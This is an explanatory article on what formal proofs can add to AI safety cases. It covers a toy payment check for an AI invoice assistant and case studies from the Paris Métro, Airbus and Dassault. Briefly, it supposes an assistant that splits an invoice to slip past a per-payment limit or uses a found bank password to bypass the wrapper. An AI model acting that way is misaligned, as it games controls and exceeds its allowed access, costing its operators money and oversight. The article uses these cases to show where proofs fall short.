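# What narrow, time-bounded formal proofs could contribute to AI safety cases

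## What a formal guarantee says and what a safety case needs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, or a model of one, satisfies a precisely stated property in every case the proof's assumptions allow. Work on it began in the 1960s, and its established users include railway and aircraft manufacturers. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases formally since 1965, and defence, aviation and health care later adopted them (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*).

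AI developers have recently become interested in both safety cases and formal proofs. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since AI is hard to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft or a reactor. A month later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described language models writing proofs of a kind that had historically taken experts years. Proofs may be becoming easier to produce, but how much of a safety case could rest on them depends on what a proof establishes. A very small program can illustrate this.

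### A payment check

Suppose a company lets an AI assistant pay its invoices, and puts a short function between the assistant and the bank. The function takes an amount in pence, adds a fixed fee of 50 pence, and approves the payment if the total is no more than £100:

```
approve(amount):
    total = amount + 50
    return total <= 10000
```

In English, the requirement is that the function must never approve a payment above the limit. A specification states precisely the property to prove. Here it is that, for every whole number *a*, if approve(*a*) returns true, then *a* + 50 ≤ 10,000. It matters that the plus sign means ordinary addition.

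A tester might try £5, £99.50, £99.51 and £1,000, and the function would give the right answer each time. But a computer stores numbers in a fixed number of bits. The largest ordinary 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647, and in some languages, such as Java, a sum beyond that wraps round to a negative number. An amount of 2,147,483,600 pence (about £21.5 million) plus the fee comes out as −2,147,483,646, which is less than 10,000, so the function approves it. Only the fifty largest of some 2.1 billion amounts trigger the fault, so a randomly chosen test has about one chance in 43 million of finding it. An experienced tester would find it by trying the largest value, but only because the tester thought of that case. A computer could also find it by trying all two billion amounts, which would take seconds. But if the function had a second input of the same size, such as the sum already spent that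 day, there would be 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs to try, which would take 146 years at a billion a second.

A proof deals with the symbol *a* instead of particular amounts. For the function as written, the proof fails at the addition, as it should. One way to fix this is to keep the code and add an assumption, a condition about inputs, hardware, configuration or surroundings that the proof takes as given. If *a* is assumed to lie between 0 and 1,000,000 pence, then *a* + 50 is at most 1,000,050, well within the range of the machine's integers. The computed total therefore equals the true total, and the function returns true only when that total is at most 10,000. This argument covers every permitted amount. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot, Delseny and colleagues, 2013) likewise reports, from experience with aircraft software, that a proof can cover a given requirement completely, which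 testing cannot, but that its result depends on assumptions, and engineers have to know, understand and justify every one of them.

The proven function can still let the company lose a lot of money. One reason is that the specification may leave out something people wanted. The limit applies to each payment separately, so an assistant that splits a £5,000 invoice into 51 payments does not violate it. No proof tool would have caught this omission. Moy and colleagues point out that formal methods cannot detect all missing requirements, and that errors in fielded systems tend to lie in the requirements more often than in the code.

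An assumption may also turn out to be false. Suppose another team changes the calling program so that it sends pounds instead of pence. An invoice for £5,000 arrives as the number 5,000, which is inside the assumed range, and the function passes it as £50. Nobody had written down that amounts are in pence, because it was obvious to everyone involved.

Finally, the proof depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must work correctly for the proof to hold of the running system but is not itself proven. For the payment function, this includes the compiler, the processor and memory, the operating system, and the tool that checked the proof. The checker is probably the least worrying of these. Kleppmann (2025) observes in *Prediction* that it is a small program that rejects any invalid proof, so it does no harm if a language model hallucinates while writing one. However, the checker will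 accept a valid proof even if the specification is wrong.

The payment function is a miniature deployment wrapper, meaning the conventional software between an AI model and the world, such as permission checks, sandboxes (closed-off environments for running programs), spending limits and credential services. The proof assumed nothing about who chose *a*, so it holds whether the assistant is honest, confused or hostile. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) builds a general method on this observation. It lets the model emit any action and proves that the wrapper still enforces its policy. The method works for boundary properties, such as spending limits, which people can state and check entirely in terms of the actions passing through the wrapper. It does not work for truthfulness, which is not a boundary property. The method also needs a large assumption, that every effect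 the model has on the world goes through the wrapper. An assistant that has found the bank password and can open a browser could pay someone without using the payment function.

### How engineers obtain proofs

No tool can automatically answer every question about every program, as a theorem of computability theory shows, and each verification technique deals with this limit differently. DO-333, the aviation industry's guidance on formal methods, distinguishes three techniques.

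Deductive proof starts from what the programmer writes down about each function. In the approach C.A.R. Hoare introduced in 1969, a precondition constrains the inputs, and a postcondition states what must then be true of the output. For the payment function, the precondition is 0 ≤ *a* ≤ 1,000,000, and the postcondition is the specification above. From the code and this contract, a tool generates proof obligations, which are statements that must all be proven. The two obligations here are that the addition cannot overflow and that a "true" result implies a total within the limit. An automated solver can prove both immediately. Loops are harder to verify. If the function added up a batch of invoices, the tool would need a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through it, such as "total equals the sum of the invoices read so far". A person often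 has to supply this invariant. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), about the Dafny programming language and its built-in verifier, acknowledges that most developers have never been exposed to the logic needed to write such annotations.

Model checking explores every state that a finite model of the system can reach. It is most useful when several things happen at once. Suppose the £100 limit now applies to the day's total, the assistant has already spent £60, and two requests for £30 arrive together. The check on each request reads the total as £60, calculates a new total of £90 and approves the payment, so the day's spending reaches £120. A test would catch this only if it reproduced that exact timing, whereas a model checker tries every possible order of the steps and returns the faulty sequence as a worked example. But the number of states grows quickly. Ten simultaneous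 requests, each at one of four steps, give more than a million combinations even without counting the amounts, and on large systems the tool may never finish. Cousot (2010), a founder of the technique described next, adds that the model may differ from the program.

Abstract interpretation replaces exact values with approximations, typically ranges, that are certain to include every value that could occur. Given an amount between 0 and 1,000,000, the tool calculates that the total lies between 50 and 1,000,050, so no overflow is possible. The programmer writes no contract, and the analysis always terminates. It is usually used to check for run-time errors, which are faults during execution such as division by zero, numerical overflow or access outside an array. However, it can raise false alarms. For example, a program might pay half of an invoice as a deposit and later compute the remainder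 as the amount minus the deposit. The amount lies between 0 and 1,000,000 and the deposit between 0 and 500,000, but a simple range analysis does not record that the deposit is always half the amount. It therefore puts the remainder anywhere from −500,000 to 1,000,000 and warns of a negative payment that can never happen. A person has to look into every warning, although a clean result can be trusted. Astrée, a successful tool of this type, keeps false alarms down because its makers built it for one restricted class of software.

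The techniques suit different questions about the same system. NASA's *DO 333 case studies* apply all three to a single flight guidance system.

### Limits in time, size and version

Many useful proofs give a bounded guarantee, which holds only for a stated time horizon, input size, software version or deployment period. These limits are easy to confuse, particularly when people call a guarantee "time-bounded".

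A time-bounded guarantee, such as "no collision in the next *T* seconds", means that the system will be in a safe state at every moment during those *T* seconds. It doesn't cover anything after that, so anyone relying on it has to renew it before it expires and needs a plan in case renewal fails.

A response deadline requires that every request made at time *t* receive an answer by *t* + *D*. The payment specification contains no deadline, so a function that hangs forever would satisfy it, because it never approves anything. Such a hang is a nuisance in a payment system but could be fatal in a brake. Whether code meets a deadline also depends on the hardware, because the same code runs faster on one processor than on another. Airbus therefore computes worst-case execution times from the finished executable, not the source code.

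A proof can be limited by input size instead of time. *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the proofs Anthropic published in October 2026 with its partner Theorem cover inputs under 64 megabytes, within a modelled processor and operating system. Such a guarantee does not expire, but an attacker can send a larger file. The guarantee is most useful when other software rejects larger files.

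The remaining bound is usually not written in the theorem. A proof covers only one version of the code. If a programmer changes the fee from 50 pence to a figure looked up in a database, the old proof does not apply to the new function. A change elsewhere in the company can also make an assumption false while the function stays unchanged. Engineers handle this with record-keeping. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023) includes build state definition, which fixes exactly what a supplier is delivering, and change control. In the literature on advanced AI, the corresponding idea is the "deployment window", the period for which a safety case applies.

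### Claim, argument, evidence

The most commonly used definition of a safety case comes from British defence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. Practitioners such as the consultancy Adelard divide a safety case into claims about the system, evidence, and the argument that connects them.

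For the invoice assistant, the claim might be that it cannot lose more than £2,000 before a person notices. The argument has three premises: money can leave the account only through the payment function, the function approves at most £100 at a time, and a separate counter shuts the assistant off after twenty payments until an accountant has reviewed them. The proof supports only the £100 limit. An audit of who holds the bank credentials has to show that the payment function is the only route, and tests have to show that the counter works. If the audit missed a password, the claim would be false even though the theorem is still true.

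A common weakness in safety cases is evidence without an argument connecting it to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI safety case for basing its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack directly on evidence, without explaining why that evidence is enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several forms of evidence, including behavioural tests, benchmark comparisons, records from real operation, and explanations of a model's internal mechanism. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), which covers software add-ons for AI agents, holds that proofs and tests cannot replace each other, partly because the language model itself remains unverified even after the code around it has a proof.

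Whether a system is "acceptably safe" is a judgement that a theorem cannot establish. In British defence, it means that the people accountable have found the risks to life tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The Ministry of Defence also expects evidence that the safety requirements are valid, meaning that they come from thorough analysis and correspond to the system as built. A proof does not help to show this. Where a project goes ahead with caveats, its managers should ask how the people who need to know will hear of them, how anyone will enforce them, and whether several might interact. A proof's assumptions, such as "amounts are in pence", are caveats of this kind, and each should be listed with the name of someone responsible for it. The list should be kept up to date, because a safety case should cover a system from first design to decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues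 complain that AI developers have mostly written theirs about the moment of release.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes, so many industries grade software by integrity level. In aviation, for example, Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes separate objectives for each "design assurance level".

To judge what a particular proof can add to a safety case, it helps to ask what the engineers proved, about which artefact, under which assumptions, with how much effort, and what they left unverified. A theorem may concern a design model, the source code or the executable, and aviation's certification rules require a developer who proves something about source code to show that it also holds for the binary. The effort varies enormously, and a proof can be much longer than the program it covers. The proofs for CompCert,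 a C compiler that its developers proved correct, have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself.

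## Paris Métro line 14: proving the train-control software

Line 14 of the Paris Métro opened in October 1998 without drivers. Computers drive its trains and open the doors. The engineers who wrote the safety-critical part of the software proved that it satisfies a mathematical specification, and advocates of formal methods have cited the line ever since as evidence that proof works on large programs. The method grew out of a difficult experience on another Paris line ten years earlier.

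### SACEM: a proof that came after the code

In the early 1980s the RER A, a regional express line through the centre of Paris, was the city's most overloaded line. RATP, the Paris transport operator, wanted to run a train every two minutes instead of every two and a half, which would raise capacity by 25% and avoid the need for another line. Its solution was SACEM, a system that calculates a safe speed from the position of the train ahead and applies the emergency brake if the driver exceeds it.

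French railways had never before given software a safety-critical role, so the manufacturers, led by GEC Alsthom, had no established way to show that it was safe. They wrote the program in Modula-2 and then proved it by hand, procedure by procedure, using Hoare's preconditions and postconditions. *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) reports that this uncovered bugs, some of them safety-critical, but was "very cumbersome". RATP also worried that the people writing the postconditions, who had the finished code in front of them, could have copied a mistake from the code into the specification, where the proof would not have caught it.

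RATP therefore asked for a second specification. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who had designed the specification language Z and was developing a successor called B, helped to write it. The team started from the system's main functions and worked towards the code until it could compare its statements with the existing postconditions. According to Bonvoisin's *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, this revealed about 20 unsafe scenarios, which the developers corrected before SACEM entered full service in 1989. Craigen and colleagues count 15 to 20 differences between the two descriptions but don't say how many were dangerous. Dehbonei and Mejia (1994), in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems*, write that the new postconditions were more complete than the old ones. The first proofs had evidently missed problems because the statements they proved were too weak.

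Craigen and colleagues report that the formal work took 120,000 hours for about 9,000 lines of verified code, or 13 hours a line. They give the length of the whole program as 15,000 lines, whereas Bonvoisin gives more than 60,000, and neither explains what the count includes. The method could not express timing requirements, so the engineers checked those by simulation. RATP concluded that its next project should start with the specification.

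### From requirements to Ada

Matra Transport International, later part of Siemens, built Météor, the control system for line 14. Its software runs on one computer for the whole line, one for each section of track and one on every train. The safety-critical program on each computer is a single task that reads its inputs, calculates and sends its outputs every 350 milliseconds, and nothing can interrupt it. This makes it much easier to reason about than a program in which two requests can overlap.

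Matra's engineers began with requirements in ordinary technical prose, first for the system and then for the software of each computer. From these they wrote an abstract model in B, which uses set theory and logic. A B model has variables, operations that change them, and an invariant, a condition that must hold in every state. Dehbonei and Mejia give a typical invariant from a train protection system: if the current speed is above the maximum allowed, the emergency brake is on. For each operation, a tool then generates a proof obligation to show that if the invariant holds before the operation, it also holds afterwards.

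Engineers turn the abstract model into a program by refinement, replacing it step by step with more detailed models. At each step, they prove that the new model does nothing that the previous one ruled out.

Suppose a line has six blocks of track, numbered in the direction of travel, and no two trains may be in the same block. The controller must set a limit *L*, the last block that a train in block *t* may enter. In the abstract model, the set *occupied* contains the blocks that have trains in them, and *L* can be any block from *t* to 6, provided that none of the blocks from *t* + 1 to *L* is in the set. If there are trains in blocks 2 and 5, the limit for the rear train can be 2, 3 or 4. The model doesn't specify which of these to choose or how to compute a limit.

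The first refinement settles the choice by requiring the largest permitted limit, which is 4 here. The abstract model allowed that answer, so the new model is still safe. (The abstract model would also have accepted a controller that always answers *t*, so that no train ever moves.) The second refinement deals with the data. Programming languages such as Ada don't offer sets as a basic type, so an array replaces the set, with *busy[b]* true exactly when block *b* is in *occupied*. A loop can now search for the limit:

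```
L := t
while L < 6 and then busy[L+1] = false:
    L := L + 1
```

The tool generates several obligations for this loop. The loop must end, and it does because *L* rises on every pass and cannot go above 6. It must never read past the end of the array, which the test *L* < 6 prevents. When it stops, every block from *t* + 1 to *L* must be free, and *L* must be the largest possible limit. If a programmer had written a loop that moves forward before checking and stops when it reaches a busy block, it would give the rear train a limit of 5, where the other train is standing. Nobody could prove that block 5 is free, and the engineer would find the mistake while trying.

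The model's last refinement uses only constructs found in ordinary programming languages, and a translator converts it into Ada. The engineers did not edit the Ada code. Because the proofs cover every path through each procedure, Matra dropped unit tests, which check procedures one at a time, but kept functional tests of the complete software.

### Size, cost and bugs

Behm, Benoit, Faivre and Meynadier (1999), in *Météor: A Successful Application of B in a Large Project*, published the supplier's figures. The B models ran to 115,000 lines and produced 86,000 lines of Ada. The tools generated 27,800 proof obligations, or lemmas. The automatic prover dealt with 81% of them, and with 92% once the team had customised it. That left 2,254 for engineers to prove interactively, by guiding the tool through the argument. Abrial, in *Formal Methods*, compares line 14 with a later Siemens system, the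 driverless shuttle at Roissy airport:

| | Line 14 | Roissy shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of Ada from B | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Proven interactively | 8.1% | 3.3% |
| Interactive proof, person-months | 7.1 | 4.6 |

Other sources give different counts. Bonvoisin gives 150,000 lines of Ada for line 14, and *Validation and verification of METEOR safety software* (Boulanger and Gallardo, 2000) explains that this total includes data as well as generated code. CLEARSY wrote the Roissy software as a subcontractor, and its *Development of SIL4 safety software for the fixed automatisms* lists 186,440 lines of safety-critical Ada and 62,056 proofs for one of the two types of computer alone. The figures show the scale of the work, but they don't support fine comparisons of productivity.

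Abrial calculated the effort for interactive proof from an assumed 15 proofs a day and 21 working days a month, not from timesheets. His figure excludes writing the models and the four-year programme to industrialise the method. Figures for New York's Canarsie line, which Siemens equipped in about 2006, give a better idea of where the time goes. Mentré (2014), in *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, reports that formalising the software requirements took 28 person-months, about half the total, while refinement, interactive proof and functional testing took 9 each.

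Matra said that developing Météor had cost about as much as conventional development would have. Essamé and Dollé (2006), in *B in Large-Scale Projects*, went further and said that B was cheaper over the whole process from specification to validation. Both claims come from the supplier, and nobody built the same software both ways to compare. They are still plausible for a company that makes many similar systems. The Roissy software had nearly twice as much code as line 14's but needed less interactive proof, partly because a tool automated some of the refinement. Reuse also helps. Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues (2020), in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry*, count more than 100 metros equipped with one Alstom product line that has B software. A company that wanted a single proven program could not spread the cost of training and tools in this way.

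Behm and colleagues reported that no bugs appeared in the proven software during later tests or early service. Lecomte (2007) wrote in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* that the safety-critical software was still at version 1.0 nine years after the line opened, with no bug detected. Lecomte works for CLEARSY, which maintains the B tools.

RATP's policy was to validate safety software independently, using different methods from the supplier's. Its team built 23 models of the safety functions and ran more than 5,000 tests on a simulator. Boulanger and Gallardo report that this work led to 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and revealed 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, counted over several versions. The developers corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the final release.

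Both accounts could be true. The supplier was describing the B code after its proof was complete, whereas RATP worked in parallel with development and may have tested versions whose proofs were unfinished. Some anomalies may also have been mistakes in the requirements that the B model reproduced faithfully. Boulanger and Gallardo do not say how many were of each kind. Line 14 therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that the finished code matched its formal specification, but not the conclusion that the project could have done without the 5,000 tests.

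### What the proof took for granted

The 400 criticisms concerned the translation of prose requirements into the B model, which no proof covered. At Roissy, the developers adapted the requirements for an older shuttle at Chicago's O'Hare airport. Abrial reports that this caused a number of problems, which they discovered only while building the model. Formalising a requirement can expose an ambiguity, because the engineer has to decide what the sentence means. To check those decisions, the project relied on people comparing the models with the documents and on functional tests that RATP derived separately.

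The proven code also had to work with code that nobody had proven. On both line 14 and the Roissy shuttle, B covered only the safety-critical third of the software. *Using B as a High Level Programming Language in an Industrial Project* (2021) describes how developers at Roissy wrote the non-critical functions, a database and the basic software by hand in Ada. The surrounding code must call the proven program's entry point once per cycle with the current inputs. If it passed an old sensor reading, the program could correctly calculate a limit for a train that had since moved. Dehbonei and Mejia therefore say that engineers must still check the interfaces between B modules and other modules.

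Track data were another gap in the proofs. To use the same program on every section of the line, Matra kept the description of the track separate from the code. The proofs relied on certain properties of these data, for example (in the toy line) that the blocks are numbered in the direction of travel. If somebody enters two blocks in the wrong order, the loop above can send one train into another, although its proof remains valid. To check the data, RATP reconstructed the track description from the tables prepared for each computer and compared the result with the original. Boulanger and Gallardo write that this alone identified "a great many errors". A second tool tested the data against safety properties written in set theory. It found real problems, and also some acceptable track layouts that nobody had planned for.

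The proofs could also rest on false rules. No prover can prove or disprove every statement in B's language, so the tool lets engineers add their own mathematical rules. An engineer might add the rule that dividing *x* by *y* and then multiplying by *y* gives back *x*. This is true of fractions but not of whole-number division, where 7 divided by 2 is 3, and 3 times 2 is 6. With a false rule, the prover can accept a false lemma. Engineers on Météor added rules and found, when they checked them, that some were wrong. In a later train-protection project that Lecomte and colleagues describe, engineers added 3,000 rules. A second prover verified 85% of them, and engineers wrote proofs of the rest in ordinary language for a third party to review.

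Finally, the trusted base included the translator from B to Ada, the compiler and the hardware. Matra used two translators, so that a fault in one would probably show up as a difference between their outputs. A smaller project, a controller for platform doors on line 13, shows how much depends on the translator. Lecomte explains that CLEARSY had proven the B model but had no qualified translator for the controller's language, so it had to test the code after all.

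To catch compiler and hardware errors, Siemens used the Vital Coded Processor, a technique that SACEM had already relied on. *Vital Software* (Dollé, 2006) describes how it detects errors during execution and puts the equipment into a safe state. It stores each number in a coded form that a faulty calculation is very unlikely to preserve. Suppose the code multiplies every value by 97 and adds a signature particular to the variable, say 5 for a train's speed and 11 for a safety margin. A speed of 40 becomes 3,885 and a margin of 3 becomes 302. Their sum is 4,187, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 97, the sum of the two signatures. If a memory fault changes one bit and turns 4,187 into 4,179, the remainder is 8. If a compiler error makes the machine add the speed to itself, the remainder is 10. In both cases the check fails and the train stops. A random error would still have one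 chance in 97 of leaving the right remainder, so real systems use much larger numbers.

This protection is probabilistic, and it works only because a metro train has a safe state it can enter. It also does not guard against a wrong specification. The safety argument for line 14 therefore had to combine the proof with runtime checks, reviews and tests, each directed at a different kind of error.

### Extending proof to data, other suppliers and whole systems

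Over the next two decades RATP tried to replace some of those other checks with proofs, starting with the checks on data. *Formal Data Validation with Event-B* (2012) explains that in modern metro control every new set of data has to be validated, even though the software does not need to be validated again. People used to validate the data by hand. Lecomte and colleagues say it usually took more than six months to check 100,000 items against 1,000 rules, while the items kept changing.

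RATP's laboratory commissioned a tool called OVADO for the automation of line 1. Engineers write each rule in B's mathematical language, such as "every signal in this territory is linked to this control unit", and because the data set is finite, the tool can check the rule for every item. *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (2012) reports that a trial on data from line 13 covered 400 definitions and 125 rules in five minutes. Another check, using data from Ada source code and properties from B models, found four false formulas in 17 minutes. Checks like these turn an assumption of the software proof into something engineers can verify whenever the data change. They do not show that the data match the real track, which someone still has to measure.

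The next difficulty was that not every supplier used B. When RATP renewed its interlockings, the systems that set routes and keep conflicting trains apart, it tried modelling their principles in B. It found the language too unfamiliar to signalling engineers, and no supplier was building interlockings with it. RATP turned to model checking instead, and since 2010 it has used a method called PERF (Proof Executed over a Retro-engineered Formal model) to assess suppliers' software.

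PERF starts from the supplier's C or Ada source code, or from a design in a graphical language. A translator converts this into a formal model, and RATP's engineers add the safety requirements and assumptions about the surroundings. The tool then tries to show that a property holds for the first few cycles, and that whenever it has held for a certain number of cycles in a row, it also holds in the next. If both are true, the property always holds. According to Bonvoisin, the work can go on while the supplier is still testing, a new version needs little more than another run, and the proofs have revealed unexpected unsafe scenarios. This is RATP's own assessment, and it gives no figures for effort or the number of faults. One clear strength of the evidence is that the operator chooses the properties itself instead of depending on the supplier's account of what matters.

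In a sense PERF returns to what RATP did with SACEM, since it analyses code that has already been written, but a machine now does most of the proving. Engineers can also ask for a proof without changing how the supplier works, which would matter to anyone assessing software from several companies.

The remaining question was whether the requirements for each piece of software would together make the railway safe. RATP had developed a common standard with its suppliers so that trains and trackside equipment from different companies could work together. Some of its safety constraints rested only on expert review, because suppliers kept their reasons secret from one another. Bonvoisin feared that engineers on later projects might misinterpret these constraints, and RATP decided to justify them formally in Event-B, an extension of B that can also describe equipment and operating procedures. Engineers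 took a similar approach on New York's line 7 in 2012. They set out the reasoning behind a safety property in a collection of separate models, each a page or two long, rather than in one enormous model of the signalling system. According to Lecomte and colleagues, a second New York project needed half the effort because it could reuse models, and RATP's new automatic lines now follow the same approach. Bonvoisin calls a complete formal demonstration of safety RATP's "Holy Grail", which suggests that RATP does not yet have one.

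Main-line railways are now adopting data validation too. In 2019 a high-speed train near La Milesse, on the line from Paris to Rennes, went through a set of points at 165 km/h where the limit was 100. It was running under ETCS, the European train control system. French accident investigators recommended that those who evaluate the validation of ETCS data explicitly use testing and formal proof tools. The new European standard for railway software, EN 50716, highly recommends formal methods at every safety integrity level, including the lower levels, where its predecessor only recommended them.

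*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes CLEARSY's attempt to speed this work up with a language model. Claude drafts rules in B's notation from clauses of the ETCS specifications, along with the programs that read the data. One rule requires beacons of the same group to be at least five metres apart on a stretch of track, and a certified solver checks it on a demonstration database in about seven seconds. Claude cannot approve rules, so each draft has to pass through the solver and then a human reviewer. The tools have already rejected a scenario Claude wrote that was syntactically correct but broke the rules of the system.

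The work is at an early stage. Engineers can check 43 of the 147 rules in the specifications from trackside data alone. By July 2026 the team had formalised 22 of those 43, along with 60 engineering rules of its own, but had run only three rules on a production database. The solver can find data that violate a rule, but a person still has to compare each formalised rule with the clause it came from.

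## Airbus flight software: proofs in place of unit tests

Airbus has used proofs to develop flight software since 2002. Its engineers changed how they worked much less than Matra's had. They still wrote C by hand, one function at a time, but for parts of the critical software on the A380, A400M and A350, they proved each function correct instead of unit testing it. Miller reports in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods* that these proofs covered significant portions of the A380's flight control and guidance unit.

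Airbus turned to proofs to cut the cost of verification. Aircraft software has to satisfy a certification standard called DO-178, and Moy and Ledinot wrote in 2013 that nobody had attributed a death to wrongly implemented software requirements since version B of the standard came out in 1992. But some projects spent up to seven times more on verification than on other development work. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) describes how Airbus used to test a function. An engineer read the function's requirement in informal pseudo-code, worked out inputs and expected outputs by hand, and ran the test on the target hardware. Colleagues then reviewed the test.

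The French atomic energy commission, CEA, had developed Caveat, a tool that could prove properties of C programs. Randimbivololona, Souyris and colleagues tried it on existing code in *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* (1999). One function decided whether an on-board computer should load a file from a floppy disk. Among other things, it had to refuse any file whose name was longer than 49 characters and any application of a certain type whose priority lay outside the range 105 to 200. Caveat proved all twenty of the function's required properties. Another module had 32 on/off inputs, which allow more than four billion combinations. Caveat proved that every combination left at least one of the module's ten outputs on.

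The team estimated that proof cut the time spent on code like the loading check by about 20%, and that an ordinary software engineer could learn the tool in a week. Avionics code suits proof because its algorithms are simple and most of its loops only fill or search an array. Permission checks in a deployment wrapper can be just as simple, and they do a similar job to the loading check.

### One function, from contract to proof

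Brahmi and colleagues work through a real function from a driver. A piece of hardware copies data from one part of memory to another and shows its progress in a status register. One bit of the register is on while the copy is running, and another is on if there has been an error. The function reports the state of the copy to the rest of the program. Simplified, it looks like this:

```
int check_transfer(channel *c) {
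    unsigned status = c->SR;
    if (status & BUSY_BIT)  return BUSY;
    if (status & ERROR_BIT) return FAILED;
    return OK;
}
```

Before anyone writes this code, a designer states the function's low-level requirement as a contract:

- The function reads the status register exactly once.
- If the busy bit is on, it returns BUSY.
- If the busy bit is off and the error bit is on, it returns FAILED.
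- If both bits are off, it returns OK.

The first line is there because the hardware can change the register at any moment. If a programmer checked the error bit and then read the register again for the busy bit, the first read could find no error while the copy was still running, and the second could find that the copy had stopped. The function would then return OK for a copy that had failed between the two reads. A test would have to reproduce that timing to reveal the fault. The proof tool records every read of the register in a list and has to prove that the list contains one entry when the function returns.

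To prove the other three lines, the tool works backwards from each return statement. The program can reach "return FAILED" only if the busy bit is off and the error bit is on, and in that case the contract requires FAILED. The tool checks the other two returns in the same way. The proof makes no assumptions about the value in the register, so it covers every possible value.

If the programmer had swapped the two "if" lines, the function would return FAILED when both bits are on, but the contract requires BUSY. Caveat would report that the proof had failed and give the condition it could not prove, in this case that the two bits are never on together. The engineer can turn this into a counterexample and correct the code. If the hardware cannot set both bits at once, the engineer could add that as an assumption, but would have to justify it. Sometimes the code is right but the prover is too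 weak to prove it, so the engineer has to finish the proof interactively.

The proof depends on a correct description of the register. If an engineer misread the hardware manual and put the wrong bit number into both the contract and the code, the proof would still succeed. The proof also doesn't check how other functions use the result. A caller might treat every answer except OK as "still running" and wait forever after a failure. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues explain in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (2009) that unit proof misses such mistakes, in which one function is written with a wrong assumption about what another does. Airbus was then studying proofs over groups of functions, but wanted to keep the groups small enough for the prover to handle automatically.

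By 2010 Caveat was obsolete, and Airbus began moving to Frama-C, a newer CEA toolbox for analysing C. *From 80% to 99%* (Correnson and Souyris, 2017) describes how long this took. Caveat had proved 96% of its proof obligations automatically, but Frama-C proved fewer than half in its first trials in 2011. In 2012 the rate on a set of Airbus modules ranged from 35% to 100%. CEA's engineers then went through the failures one at a time, and by 2016 the rate was at least 90% on every module. A company trying such a tool on unfamiliar code would probably get results closer to those of 2011.

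### Guarantees about the whole program

Caveat's proofs assumed that the program had no run-time errors. At first Airbus relied on coding rules, tests and reviews to ensure this. It later adopted Astrée, which uses abstract interpretation to check a complete program. By 2009 Astrée could analyse 500,000 lines of code fast enough for Airbus's development schedule. It specialises in control programs that engineers generate from diagrams and that run in a fixed cycle, and it gave almost no false alarms on these.

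Astrée proves much less about each function than Caveat does. A version of the transfer function that always returned OK would pass, because it never divides by zero or reads outside an array. But nobody has to write a contract, and the result covers the whole program. Airbus uses several other tools for equally narrow properties:

| Tool | What it establishes | What it analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Caveat, later Frama-C | A function meets its contract | One C function |
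| Astrée | No run-time errors | A complete C program |
| Fluctuat | Rounding errors stay within a computed range | Numerical C code |
| aiT | An upper limit on execution time | The binary |
| StackAnalyzer | An upper limit on stack memory | The binary |

aiT guarantees an upper limit on how long each task takes to run. Suppose three tasks run one after another in a 10-millisecond cycle, and aiT calculates that they take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. Together they take at most 9 milliseconds, so they always finish within the cycle. Airbus keeps the calculation simple by fixing the order of the most critical tasks when it designs the program. The limits tend to be too high, because aiT has to allow for anything it cannot rule out, and they depend on its model of the processor and memory controller. They support response deadlines, unlike the time-bounded guarantees for collision avoidance.

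StackAnalyzer examines how much memory a task uses for its function calls. Airbus sets the amount available when it builds the program, and a task that needs more will fail in flight.

Dassault Aviation combined abstract interpretation and deductive proof on the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. It had been experimenting since 2004 on units of about 50,000 lines of C, generated from a graphical model. It checked whether abnormal inputs could violate any of a few hundred assertions in the model, most of which were ranges, such as limits on the argument of a library function. Moy and Ledinot report that abstract interpretation proved about 85% of the assertions and that deductive proof dealt with the rest.

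A specialist needed about a month to set up the analysis, because the tool could not draw conclusions about some numerical functions without extra assertions. Finding these assertions took detailed knowledge of the model and the tool. The engineers who verified the model could then rerun the analysis themselves. The manual analysis it replaced had taken a month for every release, so Dassault saved no time on the first release and about a person-month on each later one. These savings are relative to manual analysis because Dassault had never tested for this property.

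### What engineers still test

Airbus still wrote its high-level requirements, which describe what the software as a whole should do, in ordinary prose. Engineers therefore checked the software against them by integration testing, which also covered timing and interaction with hardware. In 2009 Souyris and colleagues knew of no cost-effective way to prove that a complete avionics program met its requirements.

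They also gave a reason for keeping some tests that proof could have replaced. Airbus usually developed the flight control computer and its software together, almost from scratch, for each new aircraft. Running thousands of software tests on the new computer also revealed hardware defects, which a proof about C code would not have found.

In the process that Brahmi and colleagues describe, engineers test assembly routines and some kinds of C, such as code that handles linked lists, because unit proof does not apply to them. The same contract can be used for proof or testing, because a compiler can translate it either into statements for the prover or into a program that checks test results. A configuration file records whether each function has a proof or needs tests that meet the usual coverage criterion, so that every function gets one or the other. A safety case that mixes proofs and tests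 would need a similar record.

### How proofs earn certification credit

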